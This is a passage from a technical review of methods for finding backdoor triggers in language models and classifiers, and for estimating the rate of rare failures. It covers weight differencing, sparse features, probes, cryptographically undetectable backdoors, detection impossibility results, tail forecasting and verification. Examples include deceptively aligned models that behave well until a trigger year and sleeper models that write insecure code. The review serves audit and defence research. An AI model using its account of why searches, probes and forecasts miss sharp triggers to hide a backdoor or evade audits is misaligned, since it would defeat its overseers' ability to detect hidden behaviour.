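Khilar looked for triggers without running the suspect model. The method subtracts the weights of the original model from those of the fine-tuned suspect, then calculates how strongly the change in the early layers acts on each token in the vocabulary. If fine-tuning trained the model to respond to a certain word, the change should act unusually strongly on that word.

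The raw numbers are nearly useless, because every fine-tune of the same model tends to amplify the same tokens. For two unrelated clean fine-tunes, the rankings of all the tokens had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore does the calculation for several clean fine-tunes as well, and expresses each token's number as

z = (number for the suspect − average over clean fine-tunes) / standard deviation over clean fine-tunes.

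The highest-ranked token was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method picked out "ledger" from 49,152 tokens.

This method requires the original model and about five clean fine-tunes of it. Khilar makes no claims for models much larger than a billion parameters, and quotes the US research program on backdoors, which concluded that weight analysis works best on small models and gets much worse on large ones. The marks are also only a by-product of the backdoor, since the trigger still worked 97% of the time after Khilar restored all the examined weights to their original values.

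### Sparse features and linear probes

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few features from a dictionary of thousands. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one recognizable thing, such as a language or a topic. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) trained such autoencoders on two Gaperon models, which switch from English to French or German when given a Latin phrase. They compared prompts ending in the complete phrase with ordinary translation requests and with random text from the models' training data.

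In a middle layer of the 8-billion-parameter model, the best French feature separated triggered prompts from the rest with an F1 score of 0.95. F1 combines the share of flagged prompts that are triggered with the share of triggered prompts that are flagged, and a perfect score is 1. The score reached 1 when the share of triggered text in the autoencoder's training data rose from about 0.02% to 1%.

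Antoun and colleagues then tested whether these features control the behavior. In the middle layer, switching on a feature made the model continue about nine in ten ordinary prompts in French. In a late layer, the best feature still had an F1 score of 0.87, but switching off the selected features reduced the language switching by only 6 percentage points. Such a small reduction would be a serious problem for removing a backdoor, but not for a search, because a feature that responds to the trigger can lead particles to the trigger even if something else in the network causes the behavior. A feature that tracks the output language, however, would lead the search to translation requests.

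Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, applied a sparse autoencoder to the difference between the activations of a fine-tuned model and its original. The fine-tuned model wrote database code open to attack when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. The scoring rule counted a feature as active only on the 5% of inputs where it was strongest, which was 125 of 2,500. For the best feature, all 125 of those inputs said 2024, so its precision was 100%. Its recall was 25%, the highest possible under this rule, because 500 inputs contained the trigger. Crosscoders, which build one dictionary from both models' activations side by side, almost completely failed at the same task.

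The test included 1,000 prompts that gave the year as 2023, which are near misses for this trigger, and none were among the 125. To judge whether splitting would work, a tester would need to know whether these prompts scored higher than prompts without any year, which precision and recall don't measure. The tester would also have to choose the right feature from a dictionary of up to 30,720. Kumar used labeled triggered prompts to choose it, as did Antoun and colleagues, but someone looking for an unknown trigger has none.

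A linear probe is simpler: it checks whether a weighted sum of the activations is above a threshold. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024), who found that such probes could accurately tell normal from backdoored behavior in the Sleeper Agents models. According to *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, the probes were trained on generic pairs of contrasting prompts, which anyone could write. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that methods of this type need prompts that set off the backdoor. Both can be true, because a probe trained on generic pairs can flag backdoored behavior only when the model is run on a prompt that triggers it.

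A probe can also fail because it measures the wrong direction in the activations. Earlier work on the Gaperon models, which Antoun and colleagues summarize, found that the trigger's signal passes through the middle layers in a form that ordinary language probes miss. Li and colleagues studied triggers that make a model answer harmful requests, and found that adding the trigger moved the activations for a harmful request towards those for harmless ones. A probe for harmful requests could therefore give the same request a lower score with the trigger than without it.

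### Using a trace as a level function

The activation-matching scores come closest to what a splitting run needs, because they include near misses. If the scores of ordinary prompts follow a Gaussian distribution and near misses have the same spread around a higher average, the thresholds would be nearly the same as in the earlier run on a Gaussian tail. Under those assumptions, if near misses start as 1 in 10,000 prompts, after three rounds they would be about 7% of the particles for the Harry Potter backdoor but only about 0.15% for the emotional-distress backdoor.

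In practice the first of these figures is too optimistic. A run with 1,000 particles has only a 10% chance of starting with a near miss, so it would need more particles, or moves that often produce prompts on new topics. Real scores also have outliers, like the irrelevant texts that ranked alongside the near miss in the Harry Potter experiment.

The score also measures unusual activations and not failure, so reaching a high score doesn't mean that the backdoor has gone off. The run would have to check the model's answers at every stage and estimate

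p = Σ over score bands k of P(score in band k) × P(failure | score in band k).

This counts failures wherever they occur, and unlike SCARCE it doesn't need labeled failures to build the score. But a failure region with ordinary scores would be as hard to find as before.

All the experiments described here ranked fixed lists of prompts or tokens. A splitting run would keep changing its prompts to raise the score, and would probably find strange texts on which two models without backdoors also disagree. The activation matching paper suggests having a language model write new prompts based on the highest-ranked ones so far, but doesn't test this.

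Khilar's token ranking can help in a simpler way. Suppose "Quartz ledger:" appears in 1 of 10 million real prompts, and "ledger" in 1 of 10,000. Direct sampling would need about 30 million model runs for a 95% chance of including the trigger. A tester who suspects "ledger" can run the model only on stored prompts that contain that word. One in 1,000 of them contains the trigger, so about 3,000 runs are enough for the same chance. Multiplying the failure rate in this group by 1/10,000 gives the group's contribution to p. This is splitting with a single threshold taken from the weights. It would not work with random strings of tokens, because knowing one of the four tokens still leaves about 10¹⁴ combinations of the other three.

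### Backdoors that no efficient search can find

The traces described so far come from backdoors planted by training on poisoned examples. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied what a more capable attacker could do. Their example is a bank that pays a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key, and anyone with the key can change a few details of an application so that the classifier approves it.

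The first theorem applies to any classifier. It assumes, as most of cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Under this assumption, the bank may query the classifier as often as it likes, but without the key, no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows only as a power of the problem's size. For this construction, the result holds even if the bank can read the weights, although the weights may reveal that there is a backdoor.

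This rules out every efficient search, including splitting and gradient-guided search with any score that the bank can compute from the network's outputs or activations. If following such a score were an efficient and reliable way to find a triggered input, it would contradict the theorem.

However, an estimate of zero from such a search could be correct. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that triggered inputs must have a vanishing probability under the bank's data, because otherwise ordinary testing would eventually reveal the backdoor. The bank's problem is that its reference distribution doesn't account for customers who may have bought access to the key.

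A second theorem covers a bank that also sees the whole network and its training data. Even then, no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored network from a clean one noticeably better than by guessing. The theorem applies to two kinds of one-hidden-layer network in which the hidden layer's weights are random and only the output layer is trained. It assumes that certain problems are hard to solve, involving either lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) or the search for a faint pattern in random data.

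Khilar cites later work that goes further. Choudhary and colleagues extend this kind of undetectability to pretrained image networks, and Bogdanov and colleagues study a class of deep networks in which even a detector with unlimited computing power would fail.

The owner of a network may still be able to disable a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyze a defense that adds random noise to copies of an input and averages the classifier's answers. If the owner knows roughly how much a triggered input differs from the original, adding enough noise removes the backdoor's effect but makes the classifier somewhat less accurate.

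### When the defender is handed the trigger

Finding a trigger can be impossible when recognizing one is not. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied recognition as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an ordinary function f from some class of functions.
2. Chance picks a trigger x* from the distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must give a different answer from f at x*, but may differ from f on at most a share ε of the distribution.
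4. The defender receives either f with a random input, or f* with the trigger, and has to say which.

The defender sees a complete description of the function and can draw more inputs from the distribution. The trigger has to be chosen at random, because an attacker who could choose it freely could make a backdoored function look identical to a clean one.

With unlimited computing power, the best confidence that a defender can guarantee is

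max(1/2, 1 − Θ(d·ε)),

where d is the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. Θ stands for "up to a constant factor". The guarantee is good when ε is much smaller than 1/d, and no better than a coin toss when ε is much larger.

The defender wins by relearning the function from small samples. The defender collects about 1/(5ε) inputs labeled by the original function, few enough that the sample probably contains no backdoored inputs. A new function learned from this sample then predicts the answer for the given input. The defender repeats this many times and raises the alarm if the majority answer differs from the original function's. With ε = 10⁻⁶ and d = 1,000, each sample has about 200,000 inputs, and the proof bounds the defender's error rate at about 1.5%.

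In this game, rarity helps the defender because a rarer backdoor is less likely to get into the samples. But rarity makes estimation harder, because an estimator would have to find the one input that the defender is given.

The bound is of little use for large language models, because a network's VC dimension generally grows with its number of parameters. If d is 10 billion, the guarantee holds only if ε is far below 10⁻¹⁰. The general strategy also takes exponential time, so Christiano and colleagues studied defenses that run in polynomial time. They proved that if an efficient algorithm can learn every function in a class from examples, an efficient defense exists for that class. For Boolean circuits of polynomial size, which can represent practically any fast computation, they proved that no efficient defense exists. That result assumes that one-way functions exist, and that programs can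 be scrambled so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs a scrambled version came from.

For decision trees, a defense that looks inside the model can be faster than one that relies on learning. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. If inputs are random strings of bits, one in 2³⁰, or about one in a billion, reaches a given leaf that is 30 questions deep. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input therefore has at most a one-in-a-million chance of reaching any leaf that deep. A rare backdoor requires deep leaves, so the defender can check how deep the given input ends up, without running the tree on any other input. Christiano and colleagues call such a defense mechanistic, and they see the shortage of other examples as a reason for more research.

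### No detector works against every attacker

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, asked whether one detector could work whatever the attacker does. In their setting, a network is trained on N examples, which are either all clean or each poisoned with some fixed probability. The detector receives the trained network and some additional clean data, and must determine whether the training data was poisoned. Its error rate must stay below a limit α for every allowed combination of clean and poisoned data.

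The proof makes the task easier and shows that it is still impossible. Even a detector that sees the entire training set and knows the exact distribution of clean data cannot guarantee better than a 50% error rate if the number of possible examples is infinite. For a finite number |X| of possible examples, the guarantee requires

N ≥ ½ ln(2α) + √( ¼ ln²(2α) + (β|X| − 1) ln(1/(2α)) ),

where β sets how much the poisoned and clean distributions may overlap. With β = 0.1 and an error rate of 5%, records with a million possible values require at least about 480 training examples, which is easy to satisfy. Gray pictures of 28 by 28 pixels have about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible values, and N would have to exceed 10⁹⁴³.

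These numbers don't depend on computing power or cryptography. The detector fails because for any fixed rule, some combination of clean data and attack defeats it. If the distribution of the poisoned examples were also known, detection would be a standard statistical test, and it would be easy if the two distributions differed enough. Pichler and colleagues conclude that detectors must rely on some assumption about the attacker, stated or not, and they stress that detection can still work in specific cases. Microsoft's scanner, for example, relies on the assumption that the attacker used a fixed string and that the model memorized it.

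They also criticize the field for testing most defenses only on backdoored models and not reporting false alarms. A detector that flags everything would get a perfect score on such a test.

### From worst cases to ordinary training

A worst-case proof shows that a bad case exists but doesn't show how often it occurs. For example, the product of two suitably chosen large primes is very hard to factor, but half of all whole numbers are divisible by 2, so they are easy to start factoring. Likewise, a proof that someone can design a network with an undetectable backdoor doesn't show that such backdoors are likely in networks that nobody designed to have one.

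The details of the proofs widen this gap. The second theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues concerns networks whose hidden layer stays fixed during training, whereas ordinary training changes every layer. They leave open whether a backdoor of that kind could survive ordinary training. Christiano and colleagues think the situation described by their own result on circuits is unlikely to arise from ordinary training. They think it much more plausible that a trained network would be obscure in the looser sense that people cannot follow what it computes. In that case, developers could also examine the training data and the whole course of training, which the defender in the game never sees.

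There is also a proof in the other direction for one common kind of attack, in which the attacker plants a backdoor only through the labels of training examples. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that a defender with as many labeled examples as the attacker can reconstruct the rule that decides what counts as a trigger. The attacker runs a training procedure on labeled examples to get a model that recognizes triggers, and the defender can run the same procedure to get a model that recognizes them equally well. A rule that is too hard to learn therefore can't be planted this way.

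Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using rules that depended on a secret. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together when the secret was a single position in the input, but both stayed at chance when the rule was cryptographically hard to learn.

Kaneko's theorem is of limited use for estimating rare failures because it assumes the defender starts with inputs correctly labeled as triggered or not, drawn from the distribution on which the attacker trained the backdoor. Someone testing a finished model has no triggered examples until they find one, and Kaneko says that access to the weights does not provide them. The theorem covers reconstructing the rule and does not guarantee that a defender can detect a backdoor or trigger it even once.

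A backdoor can therefore be out of reach of a search even if it uses no cryptography. "Quartz ledger:" would be out of reach if the output did not change until all four of its tokens were in place. Ordinary training left a mark in the weights of Khilar's model that reveals one of those tokens, but the strongest kind of cryptographic backdoor would leave no mark that an efficient method could use. Whether large models trained on ordinary data carry usable marks has to be tested by experiment. Khilar recovered trigger tokens only in models with well under a billion parameters. Telling poisoned fine-tunes from clean ones by their weights is easier, but in results Khilar cites, the score on that task fell from a perfect 1 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion, where 0.5 is chance.

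## Estimating risk without finding a failing input

Wu and Hilton point out that importance sampling is at least as hard as finding a failing input, because its estimate is zero if none of its draws fail. Splitting also gives an estimate of zero if no particle reaches failure. If nobody can find a triggered input in reasonable time, as with the cryptographic backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues, the backdoor contributes nothing to either estimate.

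Estimating the probability of an output can be easier than finding an input that produces it. Wu and Hilton illustrate this with a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that turns any input into 256 random-looking bits. Nobody knows a practical way to find an input that gives a chosen output, but because the outputs look random, the probability of any particular one should be about 2⁻²⁵⁶, or roughly 10⁻⁷⁷.

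A backdoor would make this estimate far too low. Suppose someone changes the program so that it returns 256 zeros whenever the input begins with "Quartz ledger:", as one input in ten million does. The probability of that output is now 10⁻⁷, but the other outputs look as random as before, so an estimate based on their randomness would be too low by 70 orders of magnitude. Anyone who read the program would see the extra rule. A method that doesn't search for failing inputs still needs some source of information about the trigger.

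Wu and Hilton worked at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that looks for such methods. The center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives deceptive alignment as one reason for the search. A deceptively aligned model would behave well during training and testing only because it has other goals to pursue later. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) uses the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

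### What a billion clean queries show

The 95% limit of 3/n on the failure probability after n clean draws comes from a short calculation. If the probability is p, the chance that n independent draws are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

If p were any higher, a clean run would happen less than 5% of the time. At 99.9% confidence, the limit is about 6.9/n.

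A billion queries without a failure therefore put p below about 3 × 10⁻⁹, however sharp the trigger is. But a service that handles a billion queries a day could still fail about three times a day.

The limit holds only if someone checks every answer and recognizes every failure. If the check catches only one failure in ten, as might happen with subtly insecure code, the limit rises to 3 × 10⁻⁸.

It also assumes that the draws are independent, but queries from the same customer may not be. Suppose the trigger is a company's name, which that company's software includes in every query. If a million customers sent the billion queries, there are only a million independent draws of a company name. Up to 3 customers in a million could then have a model that fails on every query.

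The limit applies only to the distribution that produced the queries, so a billion clean queries from 2026 put no limit on what Hilton's example model would do in 2032.

### Recombining ordinary activations

Wu and Hilton's own alternative to searching is Quadratic Logit Decomposition. It estimates how often a model predicts a chosen target token, using only activations from ordinary prompts:

1. Run the model on n prompts from the reference distribution. For each one, record the activation vector at the end of the model, just before the model converts it into token scores.
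2. Whiten the vectors, which means shifting and rescaling them so that every coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1 and no two coordinates are correlated.
3. Choose a direction that leads to the target token. Wu and Hilton use the direction of the shortest whitened vector that makes the target the top prediction.
4. Split each whitened vector into a part a along this direction and a remainder b at right angles to it.
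5. Add every a to every b, including those from different prompts, and report the share of the n² sums for which the target token comes out on top.

Pairing every a with every b from 65,536 prompts gives about 4.3 billion combinations. Suppose the model outputs the target token only when a and b both take unusual values, each of which occurs independently in 1 prompt in 10,000. The true probability is 10⁻⁸, so direct sampling with the same prompts would have less than a 0.1% chance of producing the token. But the sample should contain six or seven prompts with the unusual a and about as many with the unusual b. These form about 43 successful pairs out of 4.3 billion, which gives an estimate of about 10⁻⁸, matching the true probability.

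Wu and Hilton point out that the advantage disappears if one part alone determines the outcome. If the token appears whenever *a* takes a value that occurs in 1 prompt in 100 million, the sample will almost certainly not contain that value, and recombining the sampled values cannot produce it.

A sharp trigger can create this situation. Suppose the trigger changes one component of the activations by 5 units, while ordinary prompts change it by about 0.01. If no prompt in the sample contains the trigger, no a or b includes the change, so none of the 4.3 billion combinations does either. Whitening also puts the triggered activations about 500 standard deviations from ordinary ones. The shortest route to the target token will therefore probably run in another direction, and the method will estimate how often ordinary prompts produce the token. GA-AMLS, the splitting method that Parulekar and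 Liu run on activations, misses the trigger for a similar reason.

Parulekar and Liu found that Quadratic Logit Decomposition overestimates most for the rarest tokens. They explain that whitening removes correlation but not every kind of dependence. For example, suppose a is high only on 1 in 1,000 prompts, all about cooking, and b is high only on 1 in 1,000 prompts, all about law. The two are almost uncorrelated but never high together. The method would still combine them and estimate that both are high on one prompt in a million.

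Parulekar and Liu suggest that people auditing for catastrophic risks may prefer a method that overestimates. Overestimating gives little protection against a backdoor, because the size of the overestimate does not depend on how often the trigger occurs. If the probability of the behavior without the trigger is 10⁻⁹ and the method returns 10⁻⁸, the estimate is still 100 times too low for a trigger that appears in one prompt in a million.

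Quadratic Logit Decomposition generally did worse than importance sampling. In an online exchange, *What is your opinion on the Low Probability Estimation paper*, a researcher from the Center's program calls this a negative but not conclusive result for the program's ideas.

### Calculating the probability from the weights

A model's weights must encode its response to a trigger, even if activations from clean prompts may show no sign of that trigger. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) calculates a network's average output from its weights without running any inputs through it.

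They study multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of network. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, then applies a fixed function to each resulting number, usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The network's inputs are independent standard Gaussian variables.

The method, cumulant propagation, describes the activations in each layer by their cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Higher orders measure how far a distribution departs from a Gaussian, for which they are all zero. The calculation goes through the network layer by layer:

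1. Start with the input distribution, which has mean 0, variance 1 and no other nonzero cumulants.
2. At each matrix of weights W, update the cumulants exactly. For example, a mean μ becomes Wμ, and a covariance matrix Σ becomes WΣWᵀ.
3. At each ReLU, use a series expansion to approximate the new cumulants, and drop those above a chosen order.
4. At the output, read off the mean.

To estimate a rare event, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a function that equals 1 when its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise, so the function's mean is the probability that the input exceeds 3. They tested networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, keeping cumulants up to the third order. The calculation took about as much computation as 5,695 direct samples, too few to estimate probabilities far below 1 in 5,695. For probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1 in 5,695, the method's relative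 error was under 30%. It still beat the alternatives at probabilities of about 2 × 10⁻⁸.

A calculation of this kind can account for a sharp trigger even when no sample activates it. Suppose a neuron in the first layer receives a standard Gaussian value z and outputs z − 5 when z is above 5, and zero otherwise, even when z is just below 5. Only about 3 inputs in 10 million activate it. The neuron's mean output under a Gaussian has an exact formula, so the calculation gives 5.3 × 10⁻⁸ without having to find one of those inputs.

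Rules that involve several layers are harder. Suppose a neuron outputs 1 for one input in a million and 0 for the rest. Its mean and variance are both about 10⁻⁶, so its standard deviation is about 0.001. If a neuron in the next layer responds only when this output exceeds 0.5, a Gaussian variable with the same mean and variance would have to be about 500 standard deviations above its mean to activate it. A calculation that keeps only the first two orders would therefore give the second neuron almost no chance of responding. Adding the third order would capture the extreme skew, but a short series around a Gaussian describes such a distribution poorly.

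Wu and colleagues' guarantees hold on average over networks with random weights, when the network is wide enough for its depth, so they do not cover such rules. At a width of 256, the best versions of their method needed about 1,000 times less computation than sampling with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times less with four. With eight layers, they began to do worse than sampling when they tracked fourth-order cumulants.

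How to handle trained networks and networks chosen by an adversary remains an open problem. Wu and colleagues suggest separating the weights into a structured part, which training selected, and a random part. They expect this to require a record of training or of how the adversary chose the weights. For the backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues, such a record would include the attacker's secret key. The method also needs a formula for the input distribution, and nobody has one for real prompts.

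Solving these problems would let developers train a model directly to reduce the calculated probability of a dangerous event. Ordinary training can reduce that probability only if the event, or something similar, appears in a sample.

### Extending the observed tail

Forecasting avoids the need for failing examples by measuring how close ordinary queries come to causing a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong, et al., 2025) starts from a query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer will show the behavior being tested for. Testers can measure this chance even when it is tiny. A language model assigns a probability to every possible sentence, so they can calculate the probability of a particular harmful sentence without waiting for the model to write it.

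Their method converts each elicitation probability p into a score ψ = −ln(−ln p) and takes the ten highest scores from the test. It then fits a straight line,

ln(share of queries that score above ψ) = aψ + b,

and extends it to rarer queries. The line implies that −ln p for the riskiest query shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the fitted line gives a highest elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ for 100 queries and 10⁻⁴ for 1,000. Then −ln p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of 1.5. For 100,000 queries, it should fall by that factor twice more, to 4.1, which corresponds to a probability of about 1.7%.

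The justification comes from extreme value theory. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws approaches one of three types of distribution. The tail of one type, the Gumbel distribution, follows a straight line of this kind. Jones and colleagues argue by analogy with language-model scaling laws that the scores should belong to this type, then test the assumption on data.

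"Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" uses tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict how likely Claude models are to give information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances across up to 90,000 queries. The forecast for the riskiest query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. The paper also forecasts how many queries will exceed a given elicitation probability when few or no test queries did. The typical error was a factor of about 6, compared with about 4,500 for a log-normal curve fitted to all the scores, so the result depends heavily on the assumed shape of the tail.

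A sharp trigger violates the assumption that the tail continues smoothly. Suppose 1 query in 100,000 contains a trigger that raises the elicitation probability to 0.9, and queries that almost match the trigger do not raise it at all. For queries without the trigger, the fitted line gives a highest elicitation probability of 10⁻¹² among 100 queries and 10⁻¹⁰ among 1,000. The table extends that line to larger numbers of queries and compares it with the chance that at least one query contains the trigger.

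| Number of queries | Forecast for the riskiest query | Chance that at least one query contains the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 1% |
| 10,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 10% |
| 100,000 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | over 99.9% |

A million queries would include about ten with the trigger, and about nine of those would cause a failure. But the forecast gives the worst query a two-in-a-million chance of causing a failure. Extreme value theory does not rule out such an error, because it describes what happens with enough draws and does not guarantee that 1,000 are enough. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a test set may be too small to capture the extreme tail.

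The forecast could work better for a broad trigger. If fragments of the trigger raise the elicitation probability, as they did in Li and colleagues' experiment with "BadMagic", some of the ten highest scores may come from queries that contain fragments. The forecast would then rise, though there is no reason to expect it to rise by the right amount.

When a behavior has no fixed wording, testers have to sample many answers to each query, which takes a lot of compute. Jones and colleagues suggest using importance sampling instead, as Angell and colleagues later did for fixed prompts.

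### Proving that no trigger exists

Pham and Sun used formal verification, which covers every input in a specified set, to show that small image classifiers have no trigger of a given size. Their trigger is a patch of three by three pixels that covers the same place on every picture. A gray picture of 28 by 28 pixels has 676 places for such a patch and about 5 × 10²¹ possible patterns in each, far too many to try one by one. For a suspected target label, the method works as follows:

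1. Draw a few pictures at random, for example five.
2. Pick a position for the patch and let its nine pixels take any values, while the rest of each picture stays fixed.
3. Calculate bounds on what every neuron could output, layer by layer. The bounds may be too wide, but they never leave out a possible value.
4. Use a constraint solver to check whether any single pattern could give all five pictures the target label within these bounds.
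5. Repeat this for every position. If the answer is always no, the five pictures are safe.
6. Draw new sets of pictures until a statistical test reaches a conclusion.

If a patch worked on 90% of pictures, it would work on all five pictures in a random set with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%. At most 41% of sets could then be safe, and the chance of drawing six safe sets in a row would be below 0.5%. Pham and Sun's test is more cautious and required 95 sets in one example.

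They applied the full procedure to six networks, each with three layers of 10 neurons or five layers of 50. With five pictures per set and a success rate of 90%, the procedure cleared three networks for all ten labels and a fourth for nine. Several other checks reached their time limit of two or ten hours.

Pham and Sun also tested larger networks, with up to 1,024 neurons in each of three layers, but only on one fixed set of up to 100 pictures. Across all their networks, 455 of 510 combinations of network and label passed. A pass rules out only patches that work on every picture in the set. A patch that works on 95% of pictures would almost always fail on at least one of them, so a network vulnerable to such a patch could still pass.

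The guarantee also covers only the kind of trigger the tester specifies. A larger square would include smaller triggers of other shapes, but it would also widen the bounds and make the check more likely to be inconclusive. Pham and Sun exclude triggers that change from picture to picture and leave text classifiers to future work.

Verification can also put bounds on a probability. *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) checks whether a network answers correctly with at least a chosen probability when its input is random. It uses branch and bound, which divides a problem into cases until the bounds are tight enough. Each case fixes whether a particular ReLU's input is negative, which makes that ReLU linear. The method calculates a lower and an upper bound on the probability of a correct answer in each case, sums each bound across the cases, and splits the case with the widest gap between its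 bounds. Wang and Tsiotras prove that, for ReLU networks, this always reaches the right verdict eventually.

The table shows how often it did so within two minutes for networks that classify digits (MNIST) or small color pictures (CIFAR-10). PROVEN is an earlier method that uses similar bounds without dividing the problem. For BaB-prob, the table gives results for the better of two rules for choosing which ReLU to split.

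| Network | PROVEN | BaB-prob |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 256 neurons | 70% | 100% |
| MNIST, 10 layers of 1,024 neurons | 7% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, 10 layers of 1,024 neurons | 50% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 convolutional layers with 32 channels | 3% | 33% |

These tests added a little Gaussian noise to a picture and required a correct answer at least 95% of the time. A network could pass and still fail on 5% of the noisy pictures, so passing doesn't rule out a trigger with a probability of one in a million. A stricter requirement would cover such a trigger, because the bounds hold for every input. But Wang and Tsiotras estimate the probability of each case by random sampling, so the 3/n limit applies again. Certifying a failure probability below 10⁻⁹ this way would take about three billion samples, although each would only need a check against linear bounds.

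The ten-layer MNIST network has about 10 million weights. The language models in Li and colleagues' backdoor experiments have 700 times as many and use attention, which neither group of verification experiments included.
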